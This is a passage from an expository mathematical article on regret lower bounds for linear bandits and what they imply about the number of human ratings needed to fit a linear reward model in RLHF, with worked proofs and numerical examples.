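# Regret lower bounds for linear bandits and the number of queries needed to learn a linear reward model

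## The linear bandit problem as a model of reward learning

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one action from a set and sees a noisy reward for that action only. William R. Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind, where it seemed cruel to keep assigning treatments blindly as evidence accumulated about which one worked. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied how people play a slot machine with two levers, a "two-armed bandit", according to Lattimore and Szepesvari's textbook *Bandit Algorithms*. In a linear bandit, d numbers describe each action, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights the learner does not know.

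Developers who train a language model on human feedback have a similar problem, because people can rate only a tiny share of the responses the model could produce. So developers fit a reward model, a function that scores the responses nobody has rated. If the true reward is linear in some known features of the response, fitting the reward model amounts to estimating the hidden weights of a linear bandit. In that case, theorems about how fast any learner can find those weights also tell us how many ratings a reward model needs.

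### Actions, rounds and regret

An action is a feature vector x, a list of d numbers. The unknown parameter θ is also a list of d numbers, and the expected reward of x is the inner product ⟨x, θ⟩ = x₁θ₁ + … + x_dθ_d. In each round the learner chooses an x from the available set and observes

y = ⟨x, θ⟩ + η,

where the noise η has mean zero and variance σ². A query is one request for feedback of this kind, so a bandit learner makes one query per round.

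A toy example with d = 2 is enough for most of what follows. Suppose the two features of a response are correctness and brevity, and the three available responses are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). Let θ = (2, 1) and σ² = 1. The expected rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C, so C is best. The gap Δ is the difference in expected reward between the best action and another one, which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

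Regret is the expected reward a learner loses over T rounds compared with always taking the best action. A learner who tries A, B and C once each has a regret of 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. Simple regret counts only the gap of the one action the learner recommends after making all its queries. If it recommends C after those three rounds, its simple regret is zero.

The linear structure makes the problem tractable when there are many actions. Suppose there are M possible prompts with k responses each, and the reward of one response gives no information about the reward of any other. The worst-case regret is then at least of order √(TMk), and M can be very large; Lattimore and Szepesvari give 2¹⁰⁰ as an example. With features, a rating of one response gives information about every response that shares some of them, and the regret can depend on the dimension d instead of the number of actions.

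### From bandit to reward model

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the practice of training a language model against a reward model, in these terms. An action is a prompt together with a response. Its feature vector x is the embedding that a trained network produces after its last layer is removed, and its reward is ⟨x, θ⟩. The linear reward model is thus a new last layer, or "linear head", on top of fixed features. A human rating is the noisy reading y. (In the paper, people compare two responses instead of rating one, which changes the noise but not the role of θ.) The same approach works outside language models. For example, a bookseller could train a network on past sales to predict revenue, remove its last layer, and use the rest to produce features for recommending books.

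In a real embedding, the d coordinates don't have names like "correctness", and d is often in the hundreds or thousands. The available actions also change each round, because the learner can choose only among responses to the current prompt, and regret then compares each choice with the best response to that prompt. This comparison makes most sense when the learner's choices have little influence on later prompts. That assumption is reasonable for a batch of prompts fixed in advance but less reasonable for a conversation, where a bad answer changes what the user asks next.

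The noise assumption is also somewhat doubtful. Random disagreement among raters fits the model well because the errors average out, but a bias that all raters share does not average out. If that bias is linear in the features, it becomes part of θ, and more queries only make the estimate of this biased θ more precise. The theory's query counts are therefore counts for learning what the raters reward on average.

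### Least squares and the design matrix

Suppose the learner has asked for one rating each of A, B and C and has received 2.3, 0.6 and 3.5. The least-squares estimate θ̂ is the parameter whose predictions have the smallest total squared error on these ratings. It has a closed form:

θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ xy, with V = Σ xx',

where both sums run over the queries and x' is the transpose of x. V is the design matrix. Here, with a semicolon between rows,

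V = [2 1; 1 2] and V⁻¹ = ⅓ [2 −1; −1 2].

The sum of xy is (2.3 + 3.5, 0.6 + 3.5) = (5.8, 4.1), and multiplying by V⁻¹ gives θ̂ = (2.5, 0.8), while the true θ is (2, 1). The fitted model scores A at 2.5, B at 0.8 and C at 3.3. C's own rating was 3.5, but the ratings of A and B add up to only 2.9, so the least-squares score for C falls between the two.

How far should anyone trust a prediction? Substituting y = ⟨x, θ⟩ + η into the formula leaves θ̂ − θ = V⁻¹ Σ xη. The error of the prediction for some action x is therefore a weighted sum of the noise terms. When these are independent with variance σ², the variance of that sum works out to

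σ² · x'V⁻¹x.

This expression depends only on which actions the learner queries, not on the ratings, so one can compute the uncertainty of a reward model before collecting any ratings.

For C the formula gives a variance of 2/3. A single rating of C would have given a variance of 1, so the ratings of A and B also make the estimate for C more precise. To decide whether A is better than B, the relevant vector is the difference A − B = (1, −1), for which the variance is 2. Rating only A and B would give the same variance, because C contains both features in equal amounts and its rating adds nothing to this comparison. The estimated difference is 1.7 with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is weak evidence that A is better. The same three queries therefore estimate some quantities more precisely than others, and the number of queries alone does not determine how good the reward model is.

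In the extreme case, the queried actions do not span all d dimensions. V then has no inverse, and θ remains completely unknown in some direction however many ratings the learner collects. The learner needs at least d queries just to avoid this.

The variance formula assumes that the learner fixed its queries without looking at earlier ratings. A bandit learner uses those ratings to choose its queries, so its actions are correlated with past noise and the analysis is more delicate. The usual remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to V and widen the margin of error. *Linear Bandits*, a set of Harvard lecture slides by Brantley and Kakade, bounds the prediction error for every x by √(β · x'V⁻¹x) with high probability, where β is of order σ²d up to a logarithm. The bound still depends on x through x'V⁻¹x, and the factor β makes it wide enough to hold for all actions and all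 rounds at once.

### Telling two hypotheses apart

Lower bounds come from looking at the same data the other way round. Instead of asking how well one can estimate θ, one asks whether the data could distinguish θ from some rival θ'. The standard measure is the KL divergence, or relative entropy. For distributions P and Q with densities p and q, it is the average of log(p/q) over data drawn from P. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and for n independent observations it is n times the value for one. For two Gaussians with the same variance σ² and means that differ by Δ,

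KL = Δ²/(2σ²).

Bretagnolle and Huber showed that, for any rule that guesses whether the data came from P or from Q, the probability of error under P plus the probability of error under Q is at least ½e^(−KL).

Suppose a response has a true mean rating of either 0 or 0.1, and σ = 1. After 100 ratings the KL divergence is 100 × 0.01/2 = 0.5, so under any rule the two error probabilities add up to at least 0.30, and at least one of them is 15% or more. The obvious rule, guessing 0.1 when the average rating exceeds 0.05, errs about 31% of the time with 100 ratings, 8% with 800 and 0.2% with 3,200. Lattimore and Szepesvari use 8σ²/Δ², which is 800 here, as the rough threshold. Every rule is unreliable well below it, and the error falls exponentially beyond it. Because the required number of ratings is proportional to 1/Δ², halving the difference quadruples it, which is much of the reason that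 learning a reward takes so many ratings.

In a linear bandit the calculation runs through the design matrix again. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, show that with Gaussian noise the KL divergence between θ and θ' is

(θ − θ')' E[V] (θ − θ') / (2σ²),

where E[V] is the expected design matrix when θ is true. (They set σ² to 1.) With one query each of A, B and C, compare θ = (2, 1) with two rivals, (3, 2) and (3, 0). Both are equally far from θ in the ordinary sense. The divergence is 3 for the first and only 1 for the second, because the second differs from θ along (1, −1), the direction that those queries cover worst. A small divergence here and a large prediction variance above are two symptoms of the same gap in the data.

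### What a lower bound claims

An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm's regret will not exceed some amount, while a lower bound applies to every algorithm, including those not yet invented. Lower bounds come in two main forms, which are easy to confuse.

The minimax, or worst-case, form concerns a class of problems, such as all θ of length at most 1. The minimax regret is the lowest worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve over that class. To prove that it is large, one looks for values of θ that produce data distributions close in KL divergence but have different optimal actions. If the learner cannot tell two such values apart from the data, it will choose poor actions on at least one of them.

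A worst-case lower bound doesn't imply that a typical problem is this hard, because the second player may choose a different θ for each algorithm and each T. With k unrelated actions, for example, the worst-case regret is of order √(kT), but the hard problems have gaps of about √(k/T), so they change as T grows. On any one problem with fixed gaps, good algorithms have regret of only order log T in the long run. A lower bound also doesn't guarantee that some algorithm attains it, which requires a matching upper bound.

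An instance-dependent lower bound fixes θ and gives the minimum regret an algorithm must incur on that problem. If the bound had to hold for all algorithms, it would be zero, because an algorithm that always picks C has no regret when θ = (2, 1). That algorithm does terribly when another action is best, so theorems of this kind exclude it with a soundness condition. Lattimore and Szepesvári require *consistency*, meaning that for every θ, regret must eventually grow more slowly than every positive power of T. The bound then applies to every consistent algorithm on every problem that meets the theorem's conditions, and its size depends on θ and the set of actions.

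Upper and lower bounds are usually written in a shorthand that drops constants. R = O(f) means that R is at most a constant times f, and R = Ω(f) means that it is at least a constant times f. A tilde, as in Õ(f), means that logarithmic factors are dropped too. Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2025), in *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids*, prove a worst-case lower bound that is Ω(dσ√T) for large T, and Brantley and Kakade give an algorithm with regret Õ(d√T). Up to logarithmic factors, the two bounds scale the same way with d and T, so both double when d doubles or T quadruples. They don't give an actual number of ratings for a given d, since the missing constant might be 0.01 or 100.

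### Acting and asking

Regret is the right measure when a bad choice in any round leaves someone worse off, as it did for Thompson's patients and does for the users of a deployed assistant that tries out responses on them. In paid labelling, as Scheid and colleagues point out, judging two bad responses harms no one, and only the quality of the final model matters. They therefore use simple regret, measured at the prompt where the recommended response falls furthest short of the best one. They prefer this to the probability of finding the single best response, because the best two may be so close that confusing them loses almost no reward.

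The two standards can favour opposite behaviour. In the toy example, a learner that spends 100 rounds on C has zero regret. It estimates C's reward with a standard deviation of 0.1, but V has no inverse, so the learner cannot tell whether A is better than B. A second learner spends 50 rounds on A and 50 on B. Its regret is 50 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 150 and would keep growing by an average of 1.5 per round if it continued this way. But it can estimate the difference between A and B with a standard deviation of 0.2, and it will almost certainly recommend C even though it never tried it.

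## The worst-case lower bound and its proof

In the toy example, one learner gave up 150 units of reward to find out whether A was better than B. A cleverer learner could have paid less for the same knowledge. On the hardest problems, though, every learner pays at least a constant times d√T, and Lattimore and Szepesvari's textbook gives a version of this theorem with explicit constants. Suppose that the actions are all the vectors of length at most 1 (the unit ball), that the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and that T is at least 1.5d. Then for every algorithm there is a θ of length d/√(48T) on which its regret R satisfies

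R ≥ d√T/(16√3) ≈ 0.036 d√T.

For noise with standard deviation σ, both the length of θ and the bound grow by a factor of σ.

For d = 100 and T = 1,000,000, the bound is about 3,600. The parameter θ has length ‖θ‖ = 0.0144, so the best action earns 0.0144 per round, or about 14,400 in total. Every algorithm therefore loses at least a quarter of the attainable reward on some problem of this kind. The fraction is the same for every d and T, because the attainable total is T‖θ‖ = d√T/(4√3) and the bound is also proportional to d√T.

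### The proof on the unit ball

Lattimore and Szepesvari consider 2^d candidates for θ. Every coordinate is either +h or −h, with h = √(d/T)/(4√3), so all candidates have the same length h√d. The best action in the unit ball points in the direction of θ, so its coordinates are ±1/√d with the same signs as θ. A learner who knew the d signs would have no regret. In the example, h is 0.00144, while the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 1.

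The first step splits the regret into a part for each coordinate. Let x* be the best action and s_i the sign of θ_i. Since θ = ‖θ‖x*, an action x loses ‖θ‖(1 − ⟨x, x*⟩), and expanding the square of the distance between x and x* gives

loss of x ≥ (‖θ‖/2) · ‖x − x*‖² = (‖θ‖/2) · Σ (x_i − s_i/√d)².

Coordinate i adds nothing to this sum when x_i = s_i/√d. It adds 1/d when x_i is zero, and 4/d when x_i = −s_i/√d. If x_i is much larger than 1/√d, it adds nearly x_i² whatever the sign of s_i.

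To see how well the data can identify the sign of θ_i, we compare two candidates that differ only in coordinate i. Their mean rewards for an action x differ by 2hx_i, so each round adds (2hx_i)²/2 = 2h²x_i² to the KL divergence. Over all rounds, the divergence is 2h² times the expected value of Σx_i², which is the i-th diagonal entry of the design matrix V. Every action has length at most 1, so the d diagonal entries add up to at most T. If the learner treats all coordinates alike, each entry is at most T/d, and the KL divergence is at most 2h²T/d = 1/24. In the example, T/d is 10,000, so the learner can estimate θ_i with a standard error of 0.01, but the true value of θ_i is ±0.00144. A guess based on that estimate gets the sign wrong about 44% of the time.

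But the learner doesn't have to treat all coordinates alike. It could make x_1 large for a while, settle the first sign, and move on to the second. To rule out any saving from this, Lattimore and Szepesvari count the contributions of coordinate i only until Σx_i² reaches T/d, or until round T if it never does. Call the total U_i. For any given sequence of actions, the value of U_i when s_i = +1 and its value when s_i = −1 add up to

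2 Σ (1/d + x_i²).

If Σx_i² never reaches T/d, the count runs for all T rounds and the 1/d terms sum to 2T/d. If it does reach T/d, the x_i² terms sum to at least 2T/d. The learner therefore loses reward either by keeping x_i small and never exploiting the coordinate, or by making x_i large to explore it.

There is one complication. The learner's actions depend on the data, and the data depend on the sign, so the two values of U_i come from slightly different distributions of actions. Pinsker's inequality limits the effect: when one distribution replaces the other, the expected value of a quantity between 0 and M changes by at most M√(KL/2). Here M is 4T/d + 2, and the KL divergence is at most 2h²(T/d + 1), where the extra 1 allows for the last round overshooting the limit. The change is about 0.58 T/d when T is much larger than d, and it stays below T/d as long as T ≥ 1.5d. So the expected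 values of U_i under the two signs still add up to at least 2T/d − T/d = T/d, an average of T/(2d) per sign. (The textbook has half this change, apparently through a slip in the KL divergence, and states the theorem for T ≥ d/2. With the slip corrected, the same constants hold from T = 1.5d onwards.)

We now average over all 2^d candidates. Each of the d coordinates contributes at least T/(2d), so together they contribute at least T/2. Multiplying by ‖θ‖/2 gives an average regret of at least T‖θ‖/4, with the same factor of 1/4 as in the example. At least one candidate has regret no smaller than the average, which proves the theorem.

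The proof sets h to about √(d/T), which is roughly the largest value at which the signs stay uncertain. A smaller h would make the signs harder to find, but there would be less reward to lose. With a much larger h, T/d units of information would be enough to find the signs. The regret then contains two factors of √d. One comes from h, because d coordinates share the information from T rounds. The other comes from the length of θ, which is h√d because all d coordinates contribute to the reward.

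### The same argument on a hypercube

A shorter proof works when each coordinate of the action can take any value from −1 to 1, whatever the other coordinates are. The textbook again uses unknown signs, but now each θ_i is +1/√T or −1/√T. Flipping one sign changes the mean reward by at most 2/√T in any round, so the KL divergence over all T rounds is at most T · (2/√T)²/2 = 2. This bound holds for any learner, so the proof needs no stopping rule.

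Consider the event that x_i has the wrong sign in at least half of the rounds. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, its probability under one sign plus its probability under the other is at least ½e⁻², or about 0.07. When it happens, coordinate i costs the learner at least (T/2)(1/√T) = √T/2. Averaging over the signs and adding up the d coordinates gives

R ≥ (e⁻²/8) d√T ≈ 0.017 d√T,

or about 1,700 in the example.

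An action at a corner of the hypercube has length √d and gives a full unit of information about every coordinate at once. The learner thus gets up to T units per coordinate, compared with an average of at most T/d on the unit ball. The coordinates of θ must therefore be smaller than on the ball by a factor of about √d for their signs to stay hidden. But a wrong sign loses more reward relative to the coordinate's size, because the optimal action has entries of ±1 rather than ±1/√d. These effects cancel, so in both problems an unresolved sign adds regret of order 1/√T per round, or √T over the whole run. The d signs together give regret of order d√T.

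The proof uses only the corners of the hypercube, so it also applies to a finite set of 2^d actions. With far fewer actions, the factor d in the regret can fall to about √d.

### The first proofs

Dani, Hayes and Kakade apparently gave the first proof of a lower bound of order d√T, in *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback* (2008). In their example, an action is one point on each of several circles, so it has two coordinates per circle. As on the hypercube, the choice on one circle does not restrict the others. The first published version of the proof was "not entirely correct", according to a footnote in *Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, 2008), but Dani and colleagues supplied a correct one later that year. Their upper bound exceeded the lower bound by a factor of order (log T)^(3/2), so the exact growth rate was still open.

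Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis closed this gap for the unit sphere, the set of actions of length exactly 1. They draw θ from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d in each coordinate, so its length is close to 1 when d is large. For noise of variance 1 and T ≥ d², they prove that every algorithm's regret, averaged over the draw of θ, is at least 0.006 d√T. This bound is 600 in the example, and its constant is weaker than the textbook's. However, θ no longer shrinks as T grows, and the best action earns about 1 per round.

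Their proof looks back from the end of the run. Let θ̂ be the best estimate of θ after T rounds, and take d − 1 directions at right angles to θ̂ and to each other. In a given direction, write n for the information that the learner has collected (the sum of the squared components of its actions) and e for the error that remains in the estimate. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis show that this direction accounts for an expected regret of at least half of

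‖θ‖n + Te²/‖θ‖.

The first term is the regret from exploring away from the estimated best direction. The second arises because θ has a component e in this direction that the learner cannot estimate even at the end of the run, and so could not have followed during it. The two terms cannot both be small, because the expected value of e² is at least 1/(d + n). If n is at least √T, the first term is of order √T. If n is smaller, the expected value of e² is at least about 1/(2√T), given that T ≥ d², and the second term is of order √T. Each of the d − 1 directions therefore adds at least a constant times √T to the regret.

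Because this lower bound is on the regret averaged over θ, an algorithm's high regret on the sphere cannot be confined to a few unusual values of θ. This does not hold in one dimension, where no direction is perpendicular to the estimate. Mersereau and colleagues, whose earlier work Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis extend, found that the average regret in one dimension grows only like log T, although the worst-case regret still grows like √T.

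Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis get the matching upper bound from an algorithm that works in cycles. In cycle c, it tries d fixed actions once each, refits the least-squares estimate to the ratings from all such trials, and then plays the action with the highest estimated reward c times. The trials add regret of order d per cycle. After c cycles, the squared error of the estimate is about d/c. On a sphere, the regret from a slightly wrong direction is proportional to the squared error, because the surface is nearly flat around the best action, so the c repetitions also add regret of order d. About √(2T) cycles fit into T rounds, so the total regret is of order d√T, with no logarithmic factor.

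That argument relies on the curvature of the sphere. On a set of actions with corners, a small error in θ̂ can make the learner choose a different corner, and the loss is then proportional to the error itself. The bound also contains the factor ‖θ‖ + 1/‖θ‖, which grows without bound as θ approaches zero, and the textbook's hard problems have θ close to zero.

### The confidence-ellipsoid algorithm

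There is an algorithm that comes close to d√T on any bounded set of actions. It keeps an ellipsoid around the least-squares estimate that contains the true θ with high probability:

(θ − θ̂)' V (θ − θ̂) ≤ β.

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the learner has queried often and wide in the others. In every round the learner finds the available action x and the parameter in the ellipsoid that together give the largest predicted reward, and plays that x. Dani and colleagues analysed an algorithm of this kind in 2008. In 2011 Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, gave a smaller ellipsoid and improved the regret bound by a factor of roughly √(log T). They also mention several earlier papers that overlooked that a learner's queries depend on its past ratings.

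The regret analysis starts from the choice of the largest predicted reward. Let θ̃ be the parameter that the learner picked together with x. The true θ and the best action were also available as a pair, so the predicted reward ⟨x, θ̃⟩ is at least as large as the true reward of the best action. The loss in this round is therefore at most ⟨x, θ̃ − θ⟩. Both parameters lie in the ellipsoid, so this is at most

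2√β · √(x'V⁻¹x).

The learner can lose a lot in a round only if it was uncertain about the action it took, and in that case it learns a lot from the rating. The remaining step is to bound how much uncertainty the learner can encounter over T rounds.

The elliptical potential lemma provides that bound. Start with V = λI, a multiple of the identity matrix with λ ≥ 1, and let all actions have length at most 1. Adding a query x to V multiplies its determinant by exactly 1 + x'V⁻¹x. The volume of the ellipsoid for a fixed β is proportional to 1/√(det V), so a query about an uncertain direction removes a large share of it. But the determinant cannot grow without limit. The diagonal entries of V add up to at most λd + T, and for a given sum the determinant is largest when V has the same size in every direction, so it is at most (λ + T/d)^d. Taking logarithms gives

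Σ log(1 + x'V⁻¹x) ≤ d log(1 + T/(λd)).

Since u ≤ 2 log(1 + u) for any u between 0 and 1, the sum of x'V⁻¹x over all rounds is at most 2d log(1 + T/(λd)). With d = 100, T = 1,000,000 and λ = 1, this bound is about 1,840, so the average of x'V⁻¹x per round is below 0.002 however the learner chooses its actions.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the square roots √(x'V⁻¹x) over T rounds is at most √T times the square root of this total, so the regret is at most

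2√β · √(T · 2d log(1 + T/(λd))).

One factor of √d is visible here, and the other is inside √β. If the learner fixes its queries in advance, the expected value of (θ̂ − θ)'V(θ̂ − θ) is exactly σ²d, because each direction contributes σ² on average. When the queries depend on earlier ratings, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues need an additional logarithm, which makes β of order σ²d log T. The product of the two factors is d√T log T. As in the lower bound, one √d comes from sharing T rounds of information among d directions, and the other comes from counting errors in all d directions at once.

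The algorithm is thus optimal up to a logarithm, but the constants in its guarantee are large. For d = 100, T = 1,000,000, σ = λ = 1, a 1% chance of failure, and θ and all actions of length at most 1, the theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues guarantees a regret of at most 3.8 million. Expected rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no learner's regret could exceed 2 million anyway. The theorem improves on this trivial bound only after about 5 million rounds. The actual regret may be far lower than the guarantee. In a small two-dimensional experiment, the new ellipsoid reduced regret by about an order of magnitude compared with the one used by Dani and colleagues, although the two guarantees differ only by a logarithmic factor.

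### Hard problems near every θ

The textbook's hard problems have a θ of length d/√(48T), so when T is large even the best action is hardly better than doing nothing. These examples leave open whether problems with a clear signal could be much easier, and a developer might reasonably reply that a reward model with so little reward to find isn't worth learning. The average over θ in Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis is already evidence against this objection. Zhang and colleagues go further and show that there are hard problems close to any given θ.

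Their actions form an ellipsoid, a stretched and possibly shifted ball. Let B be the reward of the best action minus the reward of the centre; for the unit ball, B is just ‖θ‖. In dimension d + 2, for every algorithm and every θ, they find a nearby θ' with the same B on which

R ≥ min(σd√T/16, BT/4).

The distance between θ and θ' shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4). The bound doesn't apply to θ itself, since an algorithm may be designed for θ, but an algorithm with low regret at θ must have higher regret at some parameter close to it.

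The proof again gives θ a set of unknown signs. Zhang and colleagues keep one large component in the direction of the original θ and add d small components of equal size at right angles to it, each with an unknown sign. All 2^d candidates have the same length, so telling the learner that length would not help. The small components are about √(σB)/(2T^(1/4)) in size, and the learner needs only roughly σ√T/B units of information to detect one of them. With σ = B = 1 and a million rounds, that is a thousand units, far less than the 10,000 per coordinate that left the signs uncertain in the textbook's problem. The total regret is still of order d√T because each unit of exploration now adds more regret. Trying another action loses much more reward when the best action earns 1 per round than when it earns 0.0144.

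The lower bound does not depend on the shape of the ellipsoid, because a linear change of coordinates turns any ellipsoid into a ball without changing the rewards the learner observes. Given B, σ and T, a long thin ellipsoid is therefore as hard as a ball, provided it has some extent in all d directions.

The second term in the minimum, BT/4, applies early in a run, when the learner has too little data to have learned much. It is the smaller term until T reaches (σd/(4B))². With σ = B = 1, that is 625 rounds for d = 100 and about a million for d = 4,096. Until then, every algorithm has problems on which it loses at least a quarter of the extra reward that the best action would have earned over the centre.

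Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret is at most a constant times dσ√T + dB (or BT, if that is smaller), with no logarithmic factor. No algorithm can avoid the dB term, up to a constant, because a learner has to explore d directions even without noise. Their algorithm first estimates the length of θ, then explores for a period that depends on the estimate, and finally commits to the action that looks best. Its running time is proportional to dT, plus terms that are smaller when T is large. The confidence-ellipsoid algorithm has to search over actions and parameters jointly in each round, and Zhang and colleagues know of no efficient way to do that on an ellipsoid.

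A rough calculation on the unit ball shows why the algorithm needs the length of θ. Suppose the learner spends m rounds on each coordinate axis, half of them in each direction, and then commits to the action it estimates is best. The regret from exploration is md‖θ‖. The squared error of the estimate is then about dσ²/m, and each remaining round adds about dσ²/(2m‖θ‖) to the regret. Total regret is smallest when m = σ√(T/2)/‖θ‖, so a shorter θ needs more exploration. A fixed schedule, like the one in Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, explores too little when θ is short and too much when it is long. At the best m, the total regret is about √2 · σd√T, which does not depend on ‖θ‖.

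For d = 100, T = 1,000,000 and σ = ‖θ‖ = 1, the learner should play each axis for about 700 rounds. These 70,000 rounds add 70,000 to its regret. It then commits to an action that earns about 0.94 per round, compared with 1 for the best action, which adds about 60,000 over the remaining 930,000 rounds. The total regret is about 130,000. The lower bound of Zhang and colleagues for the same class of problems is about 6,100. The best possible worst-case regret lies between these figures, which differ by a factor of about 20. A larger T would not reduce that factor much, because both figures grow in proportion to √T.

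## How the set of actions changes the dimension factor

On the ball, the hypercube and every ellipsoid, the worst-case regret is of order d√T. It can be much smaller when the learner has fewer actions. In the simplest case, the actions are the d unit vectors e₁ to e_d, where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The reward of e_i is θ_i, so a rating of one action gives no information about the others. This is an ordinary bandit with d unrelated actions, and its worst-case regret is of order √(dT). For d = 100 and T = 1,000,000, √(dT) is 10,000 and d√T is 100,000.

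Suppose one of the d actions earns h more per round than the rest, and the noise has variance 1. If the learner tries all actions equally often, each gets T/d ratings, which are too few to find the good action reliably when h is about √(d/T). The learner then loses about h per round, or √(dT) in total. On the unit ball, the coordinates of θ were just as hard to detect, but one action could collect reward from all d of them at once. The learner could therefore lose about h√d per round, which accounts for the second √d.

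### A limited choice in each round

A deployed assistant chooses among a limited number of responses, and the choice changes with the prompt. Suppose that the learner sees K actions per round. Chu and colleagues proved in 2011 that the worst-case regret is at least of order √(dT) when K is about d. Li, Wang and Zhou (2019), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits*, raised this lower bound to order

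√(dT · log K · log(T/d))

for any K up to 2^(d/2), as long as T is somewhat larger than d(log K). Their own algorithm attains this rate up to factors of log log T and log log K. At K = 2^(d/2), log K is proportional to d, and for long runs the bound becomes d√(T log T). The second √d is thus the price of having exponentially many actions to choose from.

The log K appears because a learner that fixes its queries in advance and wants to choose safely among K actions has to allow for the largest of K prediction errors, which is typically at most about √(2 log K) standard deviations. The confidence ellipsoid covers every direction at once, so it has to allow for about √d standard deviations. For d = 100 that is 10, compared with 2.4 for K = 16, 3.7 for K = 1,000 and 8.3 for K = 2⁵⁰.

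For queries that depend on earlier ratings, Li and colleagues build on a method Auer introduced in 2002. It sorts past rounds into layers so that the ratings within a layer do not affect which rounds belong to it. The learner fits a separate least-squares estimate to each layer and uses the layers in turn to eliminate poor actions.

For the lower bound, Li and colleagues construct a long series of questions, each slightly too hard for the data the learner has. Take d = 2 and θ = (γ, ½), where γ lies between 1/3 and 2/3. In each round the learner chooses between an action that earns zγ and one that earns zm, where z and m are numbers it can compute from the features, so it has to guess whether γ is larger than m. In the first stage m is ½. In each later stage m is the midpoint of an interval that contains γ and is a third as long as the previous one. The new interval reveals the answer to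 the previous question, but the learner no longer needs it. An interval a third as long takes nine times as much information to resolve, and z grows just fast enough for the learner's total information to increase ninefold per stage, so the learner never has enough to answer reliably. Averaged over the possible values of γ, it guesses wrong at least a quarter of the time, and each wrong guess loses at least √(log T/T)/36.

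The total regret is at least √(T log T)/144, which grows faster than the √T regret of an ordinary two-armed bandit. For larger d, Li and colleagues combine d/2 such questions in each round, with one action for every combination of answers, or 2^(d/2) actions in total. The regret is then at least d√(T log T)/288 for T ≥ d⁵. With a smaller number of actions K, a round can include only about log K questions, so the proof works through the coordinates in blocks to get the general bound. The constant is so small that the result exceeds the textbook's 0.036 d√T only when T is above about 10⁴⁷. The result is mainly of theoretical value, because it shows that no algorithm can remove the logarithm of T entirely when the available actions change. On a fixed sphere, the cyclic algorithm of Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis does avoid it.

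For an assistant that samples 16 responses to each prompt, the dimension factor depends on which response regret is measured against. If it is the best of those 16, regret grows like √(dT), up to logarithmic factors. If it is the best response the model could have written, regret can grow as fast as d√T, because the number of possible responses, K, is extremely large.

Counting actions can still overstate the difficulty, because similar actions have similar prediction errors. Wagenmaker, Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2020), in *Experimental Design for Regret Minimization in Linear Bandits*, instead use a quantity called the Gaussian width. It is roughly the number of queries times the square of the expected largest prediction error over all actions, when the learner plans its queries as well as possible. (More exactly, they compute this for each set of near-optimal actions and take the largest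 result.) Their algorithm has regret of order √(width · T), up to logarithms and terms that matter only early on. The width is at most a constant times the smaller of d log K and d², so this bound covers both the √(dT log K) and d√T rates.

Sometimes the width is smaller than both. Suppose an action consists of 10 items from a list of 100 and one item from a list of 1,000, so that d = 1,100. According to Wagenmaker and colleagues, the width is at most of order 10 × 100 + 1 × 1,000 = 2,000, whereas d log K is at least of order 1,100 × 11 = 12,100. Two selections that share nine of their ten items also share most of their error, which the number of actions doesn't reflect. For suitably chosen lists, the regret bound of Wagenmaker and colleagues is of order √(dT), while older methods give at best d^(2/3)√T, again up to logarithms.

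### Other shapes, and rewards that curve

An l_p ball is the set of actions with |x₁|^p + … + |x_d|^p ≤ 1. It is the ordinary unit ball for p = 2 and approaches the hypercube as p grows. *On the Minimax Regret for Linear Bandits* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2022) claims a lower bound of d√T/(16√3) for every p between 1 and infinity, with the same constant as on the unit ball. The paper adapts the sign-flipping proof from the textbook, and for p ≥ 2 the adaptation works once T is large enough.

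The proof of the lower bound has a mistake for p below 2. It assumes that every action has squared length at most d^(1−2/p). For p = 1.5 and d = 100 that limit is about 0.22, but the set contains e₁, which has length 1. The bound itself is also false for some p below 2. At p = 1 the best action is always one of the 2d corners ±e_i, so the learner can play only those and keep its regret to order √(dT). When p is only slightly above 1, playing only the corners adds almost no regret, so for large d the learner's regret is smaller than the claimed lower bound.

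The dimension factor also depends on the assumption that the reward is linear. Rajaraman and Han (2026), in *The Price of Hidden Curvature*, consider a learner that minimises an unknown convex loss on the unit ball, or equivalently maximises a concave reward, from noisy values. Linear functions are a special case, so the d√T lower bound still applies, but Rajaraman and Han prove a larger one. The worst-case regret is at least of order √d · T^(3/4) for T between d² and d^(10/3), and at least of order d^(4/3)√T once T reaches d^(10/3). Linear functions are the hardest case when the learner observes slopes, because a convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so an action's excess loss is at most what the tangent plane at that action predicts.

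Rajaraman and Han's hard functions contain a curved bowl whose lowest point the learner has to find. A second function masks the bowl everywhere outside a narrow tube, and a hidden matrix with on the order of d² entries determines where the tube runs. The learner must either use queries to estimate the matrix or waste many queries outside the tube, and both take more queries than estimating d coordinates directly. Rajaraman and Han state that two language models, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, developed the construction and the proofs under their guidance. They also describe an algorithm that matches the bound on these functions up to logarithmic factors, so any stronger lower bound would need a different construction.

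The lower bound for convex losses cannot be raised much further. *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with d^(3/2)√n Regret* (Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose regret is of order d^(3/2)√T up to logarithms, even if an adversary changes the loss in every round. For d = 4,096, ignoring constants and logarithms, the convex lower bound is 16 times the linear one, and this upper bound is 4 times the convex lower bound. A developer who replaces the linear head of a reward model with an arbitrary concave function could therefore need considerably more data with the same features.

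### What counts as the dimension

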